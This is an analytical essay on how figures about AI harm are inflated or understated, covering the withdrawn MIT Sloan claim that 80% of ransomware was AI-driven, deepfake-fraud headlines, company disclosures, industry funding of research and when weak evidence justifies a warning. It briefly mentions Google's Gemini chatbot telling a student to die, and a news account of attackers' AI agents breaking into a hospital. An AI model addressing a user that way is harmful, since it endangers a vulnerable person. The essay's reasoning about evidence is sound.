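The figure that reaches the public can be too alarming even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose ten research groups independently estimate what share of a chatbot's users suffer some harm. The true rate is 5%, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard error of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of estimates will fall between 3% and 7%. If newspapers report only the highest estimate, the published figure will average about 8%.

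The more groups there are, the further the highest estimate tends to be from the truth.

| Number of groups | Average of the highest estimate | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 1.3% |

The lowest estimate is wrong by the same amount, so a company that quotes only the most favourable study misleads people as badly as the newspapers do. The average of all ten estimates would be far more accurate, with a standard error of 0.6 points.

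Margins of error are less reliable when an estimate is chosen because it is the highest. A single group's 95% confidence interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true rate, but for the highest of ten groups' estimates the chance is 22%. Picking the highest figure also favours small studies, because their results vary more. If five of the groups had a standard error of 1 point and the other five had one of 3 points, the highest estimate would come from a less precise group about 87% of the time.

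### Who benefits from a high figure

People who need a high figure can add to this effect without inventing anything. A foundation with a deepfakes programme may be more willing to renew a grant if the researchers keep finding a serious problem. Campaign groups compete for press coverage and donations, and a large number helps with both. They can often choose between several defensible numbers. In January 2026, a campaigner could have announced either that Grok had made 1.8 million sexualised images of women or that it had made 3 million sexualised images of anyone, and the second makes a better headline.

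Security vendors sell protection against the dangers they describe. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, an article from a British defence think tank, criticised cybersecurity marketers for frequently announcing an AI-powered revolution in cybercrime. It argued that criminals usually innovate because they have lost a source of income, and seldom because a new technology has appeared. Vendors also make honest mistakes that happen to suit them. In 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. The program turned out to be a research project at New York University, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. ESET replied that its findings remained valid because the samples were still the first known case. That is fair regarding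 the software's existence, but the ESET researcher had also believed that criminals were using it.

AI companies have mixed incentives when they report how criminals misuse their products. A report shows that the company is watching for misuse and advertises how much the product can do, but it also invites people to ask why the company did not stop the criminals sooner. In 2026 Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, singles out the finding that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to write malware. The sample could not include criminals who work without AI or with another company's model, so the figure can't show how many attackers use AI.

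Journalists look for what is new and surprising, and a reporter who drops a story after checking a startling figure has nothing to publish. When such a story does run, politicians may cite its headline as evidence. A press release for a US Senate bill, for example, cited a headline about the "flood" of AI-generated abuse images.

### The 80% ransomware figure

In April 2025, a cybersecurity research programme at MIT's Sloan School of Management released *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper whose subtitle stated that 80% of ransomware attacks were "AI-Driven". Two of its four authors worked at MIT, and the other two worked at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

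Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI and counted every attack by those groups. This gave 2,272 attacks, including 815 by LockBit, 548 by RansomHub and 314 by Akira, which they divided by 2,811 recorded attacks to get 80.83%. The figure is therefore not based on evidence about individual attacks. A group that had once used a chatbot to polish an email could add hundreds of attacks to the total.

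Siegel and colleagues do not explain how they decided that a group used AI. For Akira, they cite a web page whose title describes the group as "Poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". That is a prediction, and their count included no attacks from 2025. They had a more relevant source for FunkSec, which the security company Check Point had described as powered by AI, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the attacks. If only FunkSec counted as using AI, the share would fall from 80.83% to 2.6%.

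The denominator is wrong too. Elsewhere in the paper, Siegel and colleagues list the yearly attacks of ten "AI associated" ransomware groups, the same eight plus Play and Medusa. The ten groups' attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811, so the supposed total of all recorded attacks appears to leave out every other ransomware group. If so, 80.83% is the eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks. It would not be the AI-driven share of all ransomware attacks even if the eight groups had used AI every time. The dates don't fit either, because the paper says the 2,811 attacks took place in 2023 and 2024, while its own list gives the eight groups more than 4,500 attacks over those two years.

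The claim became stronger as it spread. In the body of the paper, Siegel and colleagues attributed 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but in the summary they wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", which turned a claim about the attackers into one about the attacks. MIT Sloan publicised the result in an article on its website, and the trade press picked it up. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) reported that a "staggering 80.83%" of attacks were "powered by artificial intelligence" and assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* predicted in its headline that even this remainder would shrink.

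Later in 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Beaumont, who monitors many of the groups, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major one as using AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his alternative account, that professional investigators find attackers mostly get in by familiar means, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody has updated.

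Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, criticized the method more specifically in a LinkedIn post. He wrote that the paper in effect counted a group as using AI if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity", and that its authors never explained how they had established even this. Hutchins had tracked many of the groups professionally and said they did not use AI. Several groups named in the paper had disappeared before 2023, one before the first GPT model existed.

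The point about defunct groups damages the paper's credibility more than it damages the percentage. Siegel and colleagues cited old malware such as Emotet, Maze and even WannaCry as examples of AI-powered techniques, but all eight groups in the calculation were active in 2024. The missing evidence of AI use is the more serious objection. Beaumont and Hutchins could not prove that no AI was used, since an outsider seldom knows how a criminal drafted an email, but Siegel and colleagues had made the claim, so it was up to them to support it.

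MIT Sloan removed the paper and put up a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also rewrote its article. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, has an editor's note saying that references to the working paper were removed. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but if researchers still needed a way to measure AI use, they had no basis for putting it at 80.83%.

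Critics also alleged a conflict of interest. Techzine reported that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* web page lists Siegel and the cryptographer Debayan Gupta as technical advisers, a lesser role than a seat on a board of directors. The list is undated, so it does not establish that Siegel was an adviser when the paper came out. The paper's title page showed that two authors worked for the company, but the paper had no statement about funding or outside interests. It also cited Safe Security's blog in support of automated risk assessment, the kind of product the company sells.

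The correction was less prominent than the claim. The TechRadar journalist who wrote the "Only 20%" story later covered the withdrawal. The second article mentions that "several outlets" had cited the paper but not that TechRadar was one of them, and Pixel Envy found no update on the original. AI-assisted attacks have become much more common since 2025, but that doesn't make the figure correct, because it never measured them.

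### "Default business model"

The headline about deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" came from a regular newsletter, not a vendor. On 2 February 2026, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) summarised the 108 entries that the AI Incident Database had added over the previous three months. The first and largest theme was impersonation for profit, under the heading "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model".

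The text underneath describes a repeated pattern in which a fake video shows a politician, newsreader or celebrity endorsing an investment, social media companies distribute it, and victims respond and transfer money. Atherton lists examples from Thailand, Australia, Greece, Malta and elsewhere, including many imitations of Elon Musk. Some of the frauds were large. Advertisements in one entry reportedly cost 5,000 Swedish investors 500 million kronor.

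About a quarter of the 108 entries concern frauds of this kind, judging by their titles. That makes them the largest group in a catalogue of AI incidents, but it doesn't show how common they are among frauds in general. As a rough check, FBI figures show that only about 6% of complaints about investment fraud in 2025 mentioned AI. The true share is probably higher because many victims don't realise that a video is fake, but it would have to be many times higher than 6% for deepfakes to be the normal method.

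Atherton was far more careful with the individual entries than with the heading. Almost every entry title contains a word such as "purportedly", "allegedly" or "reportedly", but the heading that readers of the news saw had no such word.

Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, The Guardian's headline called the post a "study", implying that researchers had set out to measure how common deepfake fraud is. The rest of the claim came from Atherton, who had written of an "industrial fraud stack". On 9 February, TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) also called the post a study and reported that the problem had "gone industrial".

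The claim may still be true in some sense, since 5,000 victims of one set of advertisements could reasonably count as industrial, but the post gave no rate. In its next roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) repeated the phrase about a default business model but better explained what the entries represent. The editor had been running concentrated searches of news from south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. Any increase in Balkan cases in that update would therefore reflect the search, and not necessarily more fraud.

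The database had no product to sell, though the February post ended by asking readers to share it on LinkedIn. An editor who wanted a vivid heading and journalists who wanted a finding were enough for the alarming claim to spread.

### What companies tell investors

Companies that make or use AI usually prefer the public to hear less about its harms, because admitting to a harm may lead to lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Outsiders can rarely see what a company has left out, but *Whose Risks Count?* tests for omissions using official documents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements.

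*Whose Risks Count?* sorts AI incidents and the warnings in company filings into the same 24 types of risk, then checks whether each company warned about the relevant type before the incident or in its next filing. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, already had a matching warning in its filings when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But Alphabet gave no matching warning before or after changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

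| Type of incident | Incidents | Share whose risk type the company never disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 33% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 169 | 98% |
| All types | 1,901 | 50% |

Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Even when a risk they had warned of came true, they seldom updated the warning in any specific way. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks after an incident without acknowledging that it had happened.

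These omissions aren't necessarily illegal or even dishonest. SEC filings exist to protect investors, who may not care about a harm that costs the company nothing. For example, deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook hurt the people who fall for them, but US law largely shields the platform from liability for what others post. A single incident may also be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet. The study probably overstates how much companies disclose, because it counts even a vague sentence about the right type of risk as a match. It also leaves out companies that had no SEC filings, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

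Company filings can also exaggerate the risks of AI. Among the large American companies in the S&P 500, the share naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. The danger to them didn't necessarily grow as much, because a general warning takes little effort and may protect a company if investors later sue, so lawyers have reason to add one whatever the actual danger. A company can therefore write at length about possible harms while saying little about its own AI's record.

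### Industry money in research

Academic researchers could correct both kinds of error, but many who study technology companies have worked with them or taken their money. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), by Joseph Bak-Coleman, Cailin O'Connor, Jevin West and Carl Bergstrom, is the most direct study of these ties. It used public data to look for earlier funding, collaboration or employment that researchers should have disclosed.

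UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reports that half of the social media research in top journals had ties to industry, most of which were not disclosed in the published papers. The ties belonged mainly to a small group of scientists with long-standing relationships with companies. Undisclosed ties were also common among the reviewers and editors who decided what to publish. Research with industry ties received more attention from other academics, policymakers, social media users and journalists.

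Social media studies with industry ties were less likely to examine the effects of platform-wide features. The results are consistent with the possibility that industry funding "is redirecting attention from products to consumers", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). For example, a researcher might study which teenagers are most vulnerable to an app, but not whether its design keeps all teenagers online for too long. The results of such studies could all be correct, and readers would still learn little from the literature as a whole about the company's responsibility.

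This is good evidence that ties are common and poorly disclosed, but weaker evidence that money changes what researchers study, because companies may offer support to people who already work on convenient subjects. A difference in topics also doesn't establish that researchers with ties reach different answers to the same question. The clearest evidence of that comes from older fields. In 2013, Maira Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues examined reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Reviewers who declared no conflict of interest reached 12 conclusions, ten of which were that the drinks might cause weight gain. Reviewers with ties to the food industry reached six, five of which were that the evidence was insufficient. Eighteen conclusions is a small sample, but all the reviewers were judging much the same body of research.

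Companies also support organisations outside universities. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that Meta pays an undisclosed annual sum to the National PTA, the American association of parents and teachers, and that child advocacy groups supported by Meta have defended the company in publicity campaigns. The Tech Transparency Project is a campaign group that investigates technology companies, so it has its own reasons to look for such arrangements. The sponsorship is still a fact that readers of a joint announcement would want to know.

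### Withheld data

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that control of the data matters more than money. Climate scientists can measure the temperature without an oil company's permission, but most data about social media, search engines and AI belong to the companies that the research might lead governments to regulate. A company can therefore influence the evidence without paying anyone.

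Access has worsened in recent years. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow popular posts, and X restricted the automated access that many academic studies had relied on. Researchers who collected data without permission have received legal threats. *The risks of industry influence in tech research* cites two examples, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and the NYU Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising on Facebook.

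Companies sometimes cooperate with researchers, but the researchers still depend on them. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, the academics who ran experiments with Meta around the 2020 US election later conceded that their results "might have been different" if the company had changed its algorithm in another way during the study, though they maintain that their findings hold. Only Meta could have repeated the experiment with the algorithm held constant.

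Selective release by a company is also harder to correct than selective reporting by newspapers. If newspapers report only the highest of ten public estimates, readers can look up the other nine, but they can't look up studies that a company has kept private. Suppose a company runs many internal studies of a harm that affects 5% of users, each with a standard error of 2 points, and releases only the results below 5%. The released studies will average about 3.4%. An outsider who averages all of them will underestimate the harm, and will become more confident in the wrong figure as the company releases more studies. A campaign group that released only its results above 5% would produce an average of about 6.6%.

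This too can happen without bad intentions. A company's research team could be entirely honest, but its lawyers may advise against releasing a worrying result because a court could use it as evidence, and approve a reassuring one because it carries no such risk.

### Political pressure

Governments can also affect how much evidence exists. In the United States, investigations by Republicans in Congress preceded the decline of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Then, in April 2025, the National Science Foundation, one of the main public funders of American research, began cancelling grants for work on misinformation and other subjects. Supporters of the cancellations regarded much of the misinformation research as a pretext for censorship.

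Chou (2026) writes in *The Future of Online Misinformation Research* that threats to research on health communication, social media and misinformation undermine science and democracy, and that studies of health misinformation remain critically important. Chou is a health communication scholar and former National Cancer Institute official, so this view comes from inside the field, but it may still be right. The investigations and cancellations show that politicians objected to the research, but not that its findings were wrong.

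Cuts of this kind remove both alarming and reassuring results, because researchers who found that misinformation was rare needed grants as much as those who found it everywhere. But security vendors, AI companies and campaign groups don't depend on the National Science Foundation, so they can keep publishing when university teams cannot. A larger share of the claims the public hears about AI harm may then come from organisations with a stake in either alarm or reassurance. The remaining researchers may also avoid subjects that could lose them their funding, and readers won't know which studies were never proposed.

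### A motive is a reason to check

Nearly everyone who publishes a figure about AI harm has some interest in it, so readers who reject every interested source will have few left. A calculation shows how much weight a motive should carry. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of AI fraud is widespread. A disinterested researcher would report that it is widespread 90% of the time if this were true, and 10% of the time if it weren't. A vendor would also report it 90% of the time if it were true, but 60% of the time if it weren't.

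| Who reports that the fraud is widespread | Chance that it is, before the report | Chance that it is, after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested researcher | 50% | 90% |
| Vendor | 50% | 60% |

The vendor's report deserves much less weight, but it still shouldn't make the reader think the fraud is less likely than before. That would make sense only if the vendor were more likely to raise the alarm when there was no danger than when there was. Similarly, a company that announces its chatbot is safe would probably have said so anyway, so the announcement is weak evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger.

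Critics have interests as well. Beaumont and Hutchins write for large online audiences that enjoy seeing a famous university embarrassed. Beaumont's statement that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing" was as absolute as the claim it answered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues work at universities that would benefit if governments paid for more independent research. Researchers who warned against exaggerating misinformation have ties to industry. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of the 2024 Nature review, took part in the experiments with Meta, and another co-author, David Rothschild, works for Microsoft. None of this makes their arguments wrong, but a reader who discounts the ransomware paper because of Safe Security should apply the same test to these critics.

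Disclosure helps readers decide what to check first. They might check whether a vendor defines an attack too broadly, or which results an AI company has not released. But they still have to check the claim itself. Anyone could have found the problem with the 80% figure by adding up the numbers in the paper, without knowing who advised Safe Security.

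## When to warn on weak evidence

Checking a claim takes time, so a monitor may have to decide whether to warn people before anyone knows how likely a harm is. Even an unlikely harm can justify a warning if it would be severe and the precautions require little money or effort.

### The warning threshold

Suppose a monitor hears of a possible flaw in hospital software. A warning costs C whether or not attackers ever use the flaw, because staff spend time installing a patch and some people worry needlessly. If an attack would otherwise have come, the warning averts a loss of L. When the probability of an attack is *p*, the warning averts *p* × L on average, so it is worth giving if

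*p* × L > C, or *p* > C/L

With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 2%. A hundred warnings about attacks that each had a 5% chance of happening would cost 100 in total and avert losses of about 250, even though about 95 of the attacks would never have happened.

It can therefore be right to warn of an attack that has a 5% chance of happening, but it would be false to say that attackers *will* strike. Monitors who treat a warning as a prediction will either overstate the threat or fail to warn. The table shows three policies for 100 threats, each with a 10% chance of happening.

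| What the monitor does | Cost of warnings | Losses averted | False predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns and gives the probability | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| Warns and says that each attack will happen | 100 | 500 | 90 |
| Warns only if an attack is more likely than not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious monitor in the last row never says anything false, and the hospitals suffer ten attacks they could have prevented.

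The threshold also depends on what people are asked to do, so the same evidence can justify one measure and not another. A patch that costs 1 is worthwhile at a probability of 2%, but disconnecting the hospital from the internet for a week might cost 20, which would require 40%.

When evidence is weak, nobody knows *p* exactly, but the monitor only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold. If the plausible range runs from 5% to 30%, the patch is worthwhile at every value in that range. The size of the loss needs evidence too. Anyone who can set L at a million without justifying it can defend a warning about almost anything, since the threshold falls to one in a million.

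### What alarm costs

C includes any harm the warning itself does. The most relevant experiments tested warnings about disinformation (falsehoods spread deliberately). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarmist article, a balanced one or nothing. Both articles described the same studies in almost the same words, but the balanced one added research on how few people disinformation reaches and how little it persuades them. The table shows how readers' answers on seven-point scales differed from those of people who read nothing, with 95% intervals.

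| Outcome | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that made-up news is a serious problem | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | +0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |
| Satisfaction with American democracy | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |
| Acceptance of election results | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.12) | +0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30) |

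The alarmist article's effects were small, around a tenth of a standard deviation, and the intervals for speech and satisfaction almost include zero. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch want further tests of the result on satisfaction. *Too Much Alarmism*, by Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with about 2,300 people each in Austria and the Czech Republic. In its preliminary results, alarmist messages increased polarisation compared with calmer ones but did not change satisfaction with democracy. Whether greater support for restricting speech is harmful depends on one's politics, since someone who thinks platforms remove too little would call it a benefit.

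The balanced article had a much larger effect, partly because people who read nothing already rated the problem at 5.6 out of 7, which left little room for more alarm. But the article may have been less balanced than its name suggests. When readers in a small pilot rated how big a problem each article said made-up news was, they gave the alarmist article 6.7 out of 7 and the balanced one 2.2. The experiment therefore compared an alarmist article with a nearly reassuring one, and an article rated near the middle of the scale might have had different effects. If disinformation is a serious threat, lowering people's concern by 0.81 points could also do harm.

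In late 2022, another team tested whether efforts against misinformation make people doubt accurate information too. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts with fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation, or news coverage of the problem, and compared them with a control group. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false claims on a four-point scale. Among Americans, news coverage of misinformation without context lowered ratings of false claims by 0.14 points, but also lowered ratings of true ones by 0.13.

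That is a poor tradeoff for people who mostly see accurate information. If 95 of every 100 claims someone sees are true, and the warning lowers belief in each claim by these amounts, it reduces total belief in true claims about 17 times as much as total belief in false ones. Still, one false belief about a medicine may matter more than mild doubt about a dozen accurate news stories.

Fact-checks worked better, lowering Americans' ratings of false claims by 0.35 points or more and making people better at telling true claims from false ones. In Poland, news coverage without context made people worse at this, while in Hong Kong the researchers found no significant effects. Telling readers that misinformation is uncommon did not prevent the extra scepticism. But that message contained no figures, and more than a third of all participants failed a question that checked whether they had noticed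 what their posts emphasised.

When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch plausibly expect the effects of repeated warnings to accumulate, but neither experiment tested this. The measured harm from a single alarming message is therefore small and perhaps brief, but we don't know how much harm years of such messages do.

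### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Warnings about deepfakes could do a more specific kind of harm. *The (un)intended consequences of emphasizing the threats of mis-and disinformation* argues that constant talk of fakes may lead people to overestimate how common they are and to distrust authentic news. Politicians can take advantage of that distrust. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of one of her rallies, although thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures of it.

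Jackson and Conroy (2024) note the irony in *Apocalypse later* that, after months of warnings about fake images, Trump was calling a real one fake. Researchers call the advantage that people accused of wrongdoing gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated the "liar's dividend". Trump used the same tactic for a slightly different purpose, to deny that his opponent was popular.

The episode shows that the accusation is easy to make, but not how many people believed it or whether warnings made it more convincing. Image generators had become so good that the claim would have been plausible even without warnings. Still, a monitor can limit the risk by identifying particular fakes and explaining the evidence, because a general warning that no video can be trusted any more is much more useful to liars.

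Alarm also competes with other problems for attention. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, worry that talk of AI deciding elections distracts from fake nudes that humiliate women in public life, and from older threats to fair elections such as purges of voter rolls. They also fear that governments will respond with broad rules that restrict legitimate speech. But they accept that overreacting to AI's risks may, on average, do less harm than underreacting. Listing the harms of alarm can't settle whether to warn, because the list leaves out L.

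### What false reassurance costs

Telling people that they can ignore a threat is also a decision under uncertainty. If a precaution is worth taking once the chance of harm exceeds 2%, a monitor should be at least 98% sure that the harm won't happen before advising people to skip the precaution.

Someone can correctly reject an exaggerated claim and still be wrong to dismiss the underlying risk. The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, and people had good reason to distrust that figure, but this was no reason to think that AI would remain unimportant to attackers.

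A month after that paper, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made more modest claims in its forecast *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" (roughly 80–90% on the British government's standard scale) that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions, mainly by improving existing methods. It considered fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" (25–35%) in that period.

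The predicted rise in cyberattacks was slow to appear. In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, nevertheless warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws at a rate that matched the surge in discoveries.

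Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", in which an AI agent searches for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. They combined these programs, originally meant for testing an organisation's defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The results ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

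The officials stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. At a hacker conference in November, an analyst from the security company CrowdStrike described one such attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, with few other instructions. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a common type of flaw.

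The rise supports the NCSC's 2025 forecast, which predicted more attacks by familiar means. It doesn't support the 80% figure, which described attacks in earlier years, or the view of people who dismissed AI-assisted attacks altogether. A hospital that put off its patches after reading about the discredited paper in 2025 would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though the criticism of the paper was correct.

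It is still unclear how much the rise added to total harm. The NCSC's announcement gave no count, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. These attacks are also easy to detect because they produce a lot of suspicious network traffic, and investigators who have recently heard of the tools are more likely to recognise them. Some of the attackers would have broken in by other means. But the NCSC hears from organisations across many sectors and knows its own caseload, so its statement is good evidence that attackers are using AI more, though weaker evidence about how many additional organisations have suffered damage.

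Capabilities may also be changing faster than the 2025 forecast allowed for. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, after two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The exercise result is evidence of what attackers with such models could do, so it is a reason to raise *p*, but it isn't a record of attacks.

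Horne's warning on 3 November was reasonable before any of this evidence arrived, and would have been even if no rise had followed. The NCSC says that ordinary good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. Installing available patches is a small burden compared with losing a hospital's systems, and it protects against human attackers too.

The agency's annual review judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. But the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) stated that the UK was "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which left out a 10–20% chance that no such attack would happen. A power station operator should take the same precautions at 85% as at 100%, so the headline was less accurate without strengthening the advice.

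### How much evidence should policy require?

Governments face the same decision with higher stakes, because a law is more burdensome than a warning and harder to withdraw. In a 2025 article in Science, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding rather than hype. They also argued that policy should produce better evidence, for instance by making companies disclose more and protecting outside researchers who test their systems.

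Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned earlier that year that demands for evidence can go too far. If regulators act only on well-documented harms, they will systematically neglect others, such as new or hard-to-measure ones. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. AI companies are in a similar position, since they hold much of the data that would show whether their products do harm.

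The historical comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it is selective. Tobacco and fossil fuels are famous examples because the danger was real. Some governments have acted on exaggerated fears, and laws against misinformation have put journalists in prison. Neither kind of example shows how often early action turns out to be right.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The value of waiting depends on how quickly better evidence will come and how much harm could happen first. If a threat has a 10% chance of being real, and C = 1 and L = 50 as before, acting now gains 4 on average (0.1 × 50 − 1). If a month of research could show whether the threat was real before any harm occurred, waiting would gain 4.9 on average (0.1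 × 49), because the government could act only when necessary. But if a fifth of the loss would happen during that month, waiting would gain only 3.9.

Much of the dispute is easier to resolve when each measure has its own threshold. A duty to report serious incidents costs companies relatively little and produces the evidence that critics of regulation ask for, so it makes sense even when the probability of harm is low. Bommasani and Casper largely agree about such measures. Casper and colleagues argue that regulators' first objective should be helping researchers identify and study risks. The disagreement is harder to resolve for expensive measures, such as blocking a model's release, when the harm would be severe and the evidence may not come in time. The formula can't settle it because the two sides disagree about the values of *p*, C and L, and sometimes about whose losses should count.

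### Does precaution justify exaggeration?

Some campaigners might accept all this and still prefer to exaggerate. If people ignore a 5% risk they should take seriously, calling it 50% could lead them to do the right thing.

But people differ in what they stand to lose, so an exaggerated warning can hurt some without helping others. Suppose the true risk of an attack is 5%. A hospital with a threshold of 2% should install a security system whether it is told the risk is 5% or 50%. A small shop might have to pay 10 for the same system to avert a loss of 50, so its threshold is 20%. If the shop believes the 50% figure, it will pay 10 for protection worth 2.5 on average.

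Exaggeration also weakens later warnings. In the earlier example of 100 threats, a monitor that said every attack would happen averted as much loss as an honest one. But after 90 of those attacks did not happen, fewer hospitals would listen. If three-quarters of the hospitals ignored the next 100 warnings, those warnings would avert losses of 125 rather than 500. An honest monitor would also warn of 90 attacks that never came, and some hospitals would lose patience with it too. But they would have less reason to feel misled, because the monitor had told them to expect about 90 false alarms.

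Exaggeration is most tempting when an audience hears "5%" as "it won't happen". In a single emergency, a false statement might then protect people whom an accurate one would not. But a monitor can usually stress how severe the harm would be and how easy it is to prevent without misstating its probability, *p*. For example, it can say that there is a one in twenty chance of an attack, that an attack could close the hospital for weeks, and that the patch takes an afternoon. Where people are already worried, exaggeration may gain little. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study, an alarmist article raised concern by only 0.17 points on a seven-point scale.

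### When a warning prevents the harm

A warning that works can look false afterward. Suppose that 20 of 100 hospitals will suffer an attack if none installs a patch. After a warning, 90 install it, which cuts their risk from 20% to 2%. About four hospitals then suffer an attack, two with the patch and two without. A critic could say that the monitor exaggerated the danger fivefold, although its forecast of what would happen if no hospital installed the patch was right.

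People often call this the prevention paradox. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term for a different problem, that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person.) In the late 1990s, for example, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the millennium bug, which arose because software stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed on 1 January 2000, and some commentators concluded that the danger had been a hoax, while engineers replied that the repairs had worked.

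Both explanations could be partly right. Countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But some of those countries relied less on computers, and many benefited from corrections that foreign suppliers had made. Neither the absence of a disaster nor the amount spent was enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The paradox can also be used to excuse failed predictions. Someone who predicted that AI would decide the 2024 elections could claim that the warnings had prevented it, and a monitor that always reasoned this way could never be shown to be wrong. To make the claim credible, a monitor needs to show that people took precautions because of the warning, that those precautions could plausibly have worked, and that similar people who did not take them fared worse.

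In the hospital example, that means comparing the 90 that installed the patch with the ten that did not. Even then the evidence may be weak, because if each unpatched hospital has a 20% risk, there is about an 11% chance that all ten escape. The unpatched hospitals may also have weaker security in other ways, which would make the patch look more effective than it was.

The NCSC may face this problem soon. If organisations respond to Horne's warning and no unprecedented rise follows, critics could call the warning a false alarm. The agency could then check whether attackers had broken into a larger share of networks without the available patches, and whether attacks on those networks had increased.

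## How to state, score and correct a claim

Many of the errors described so far would have been obvious if the claim had included a few more facts. A complete public claim about AI harm gives:

1. the event counted, and the rule for borderline cases
2. the population and the period
3. the denominator
4. the comparison without AI, meaning what would probably have happened anyway
5. the range, allowing for misclassified cases as well as chance
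6. the confidence, and the grounds for it
7. who paid for the work, and what they sell or campaign for
8. what evidence would change the estimate.

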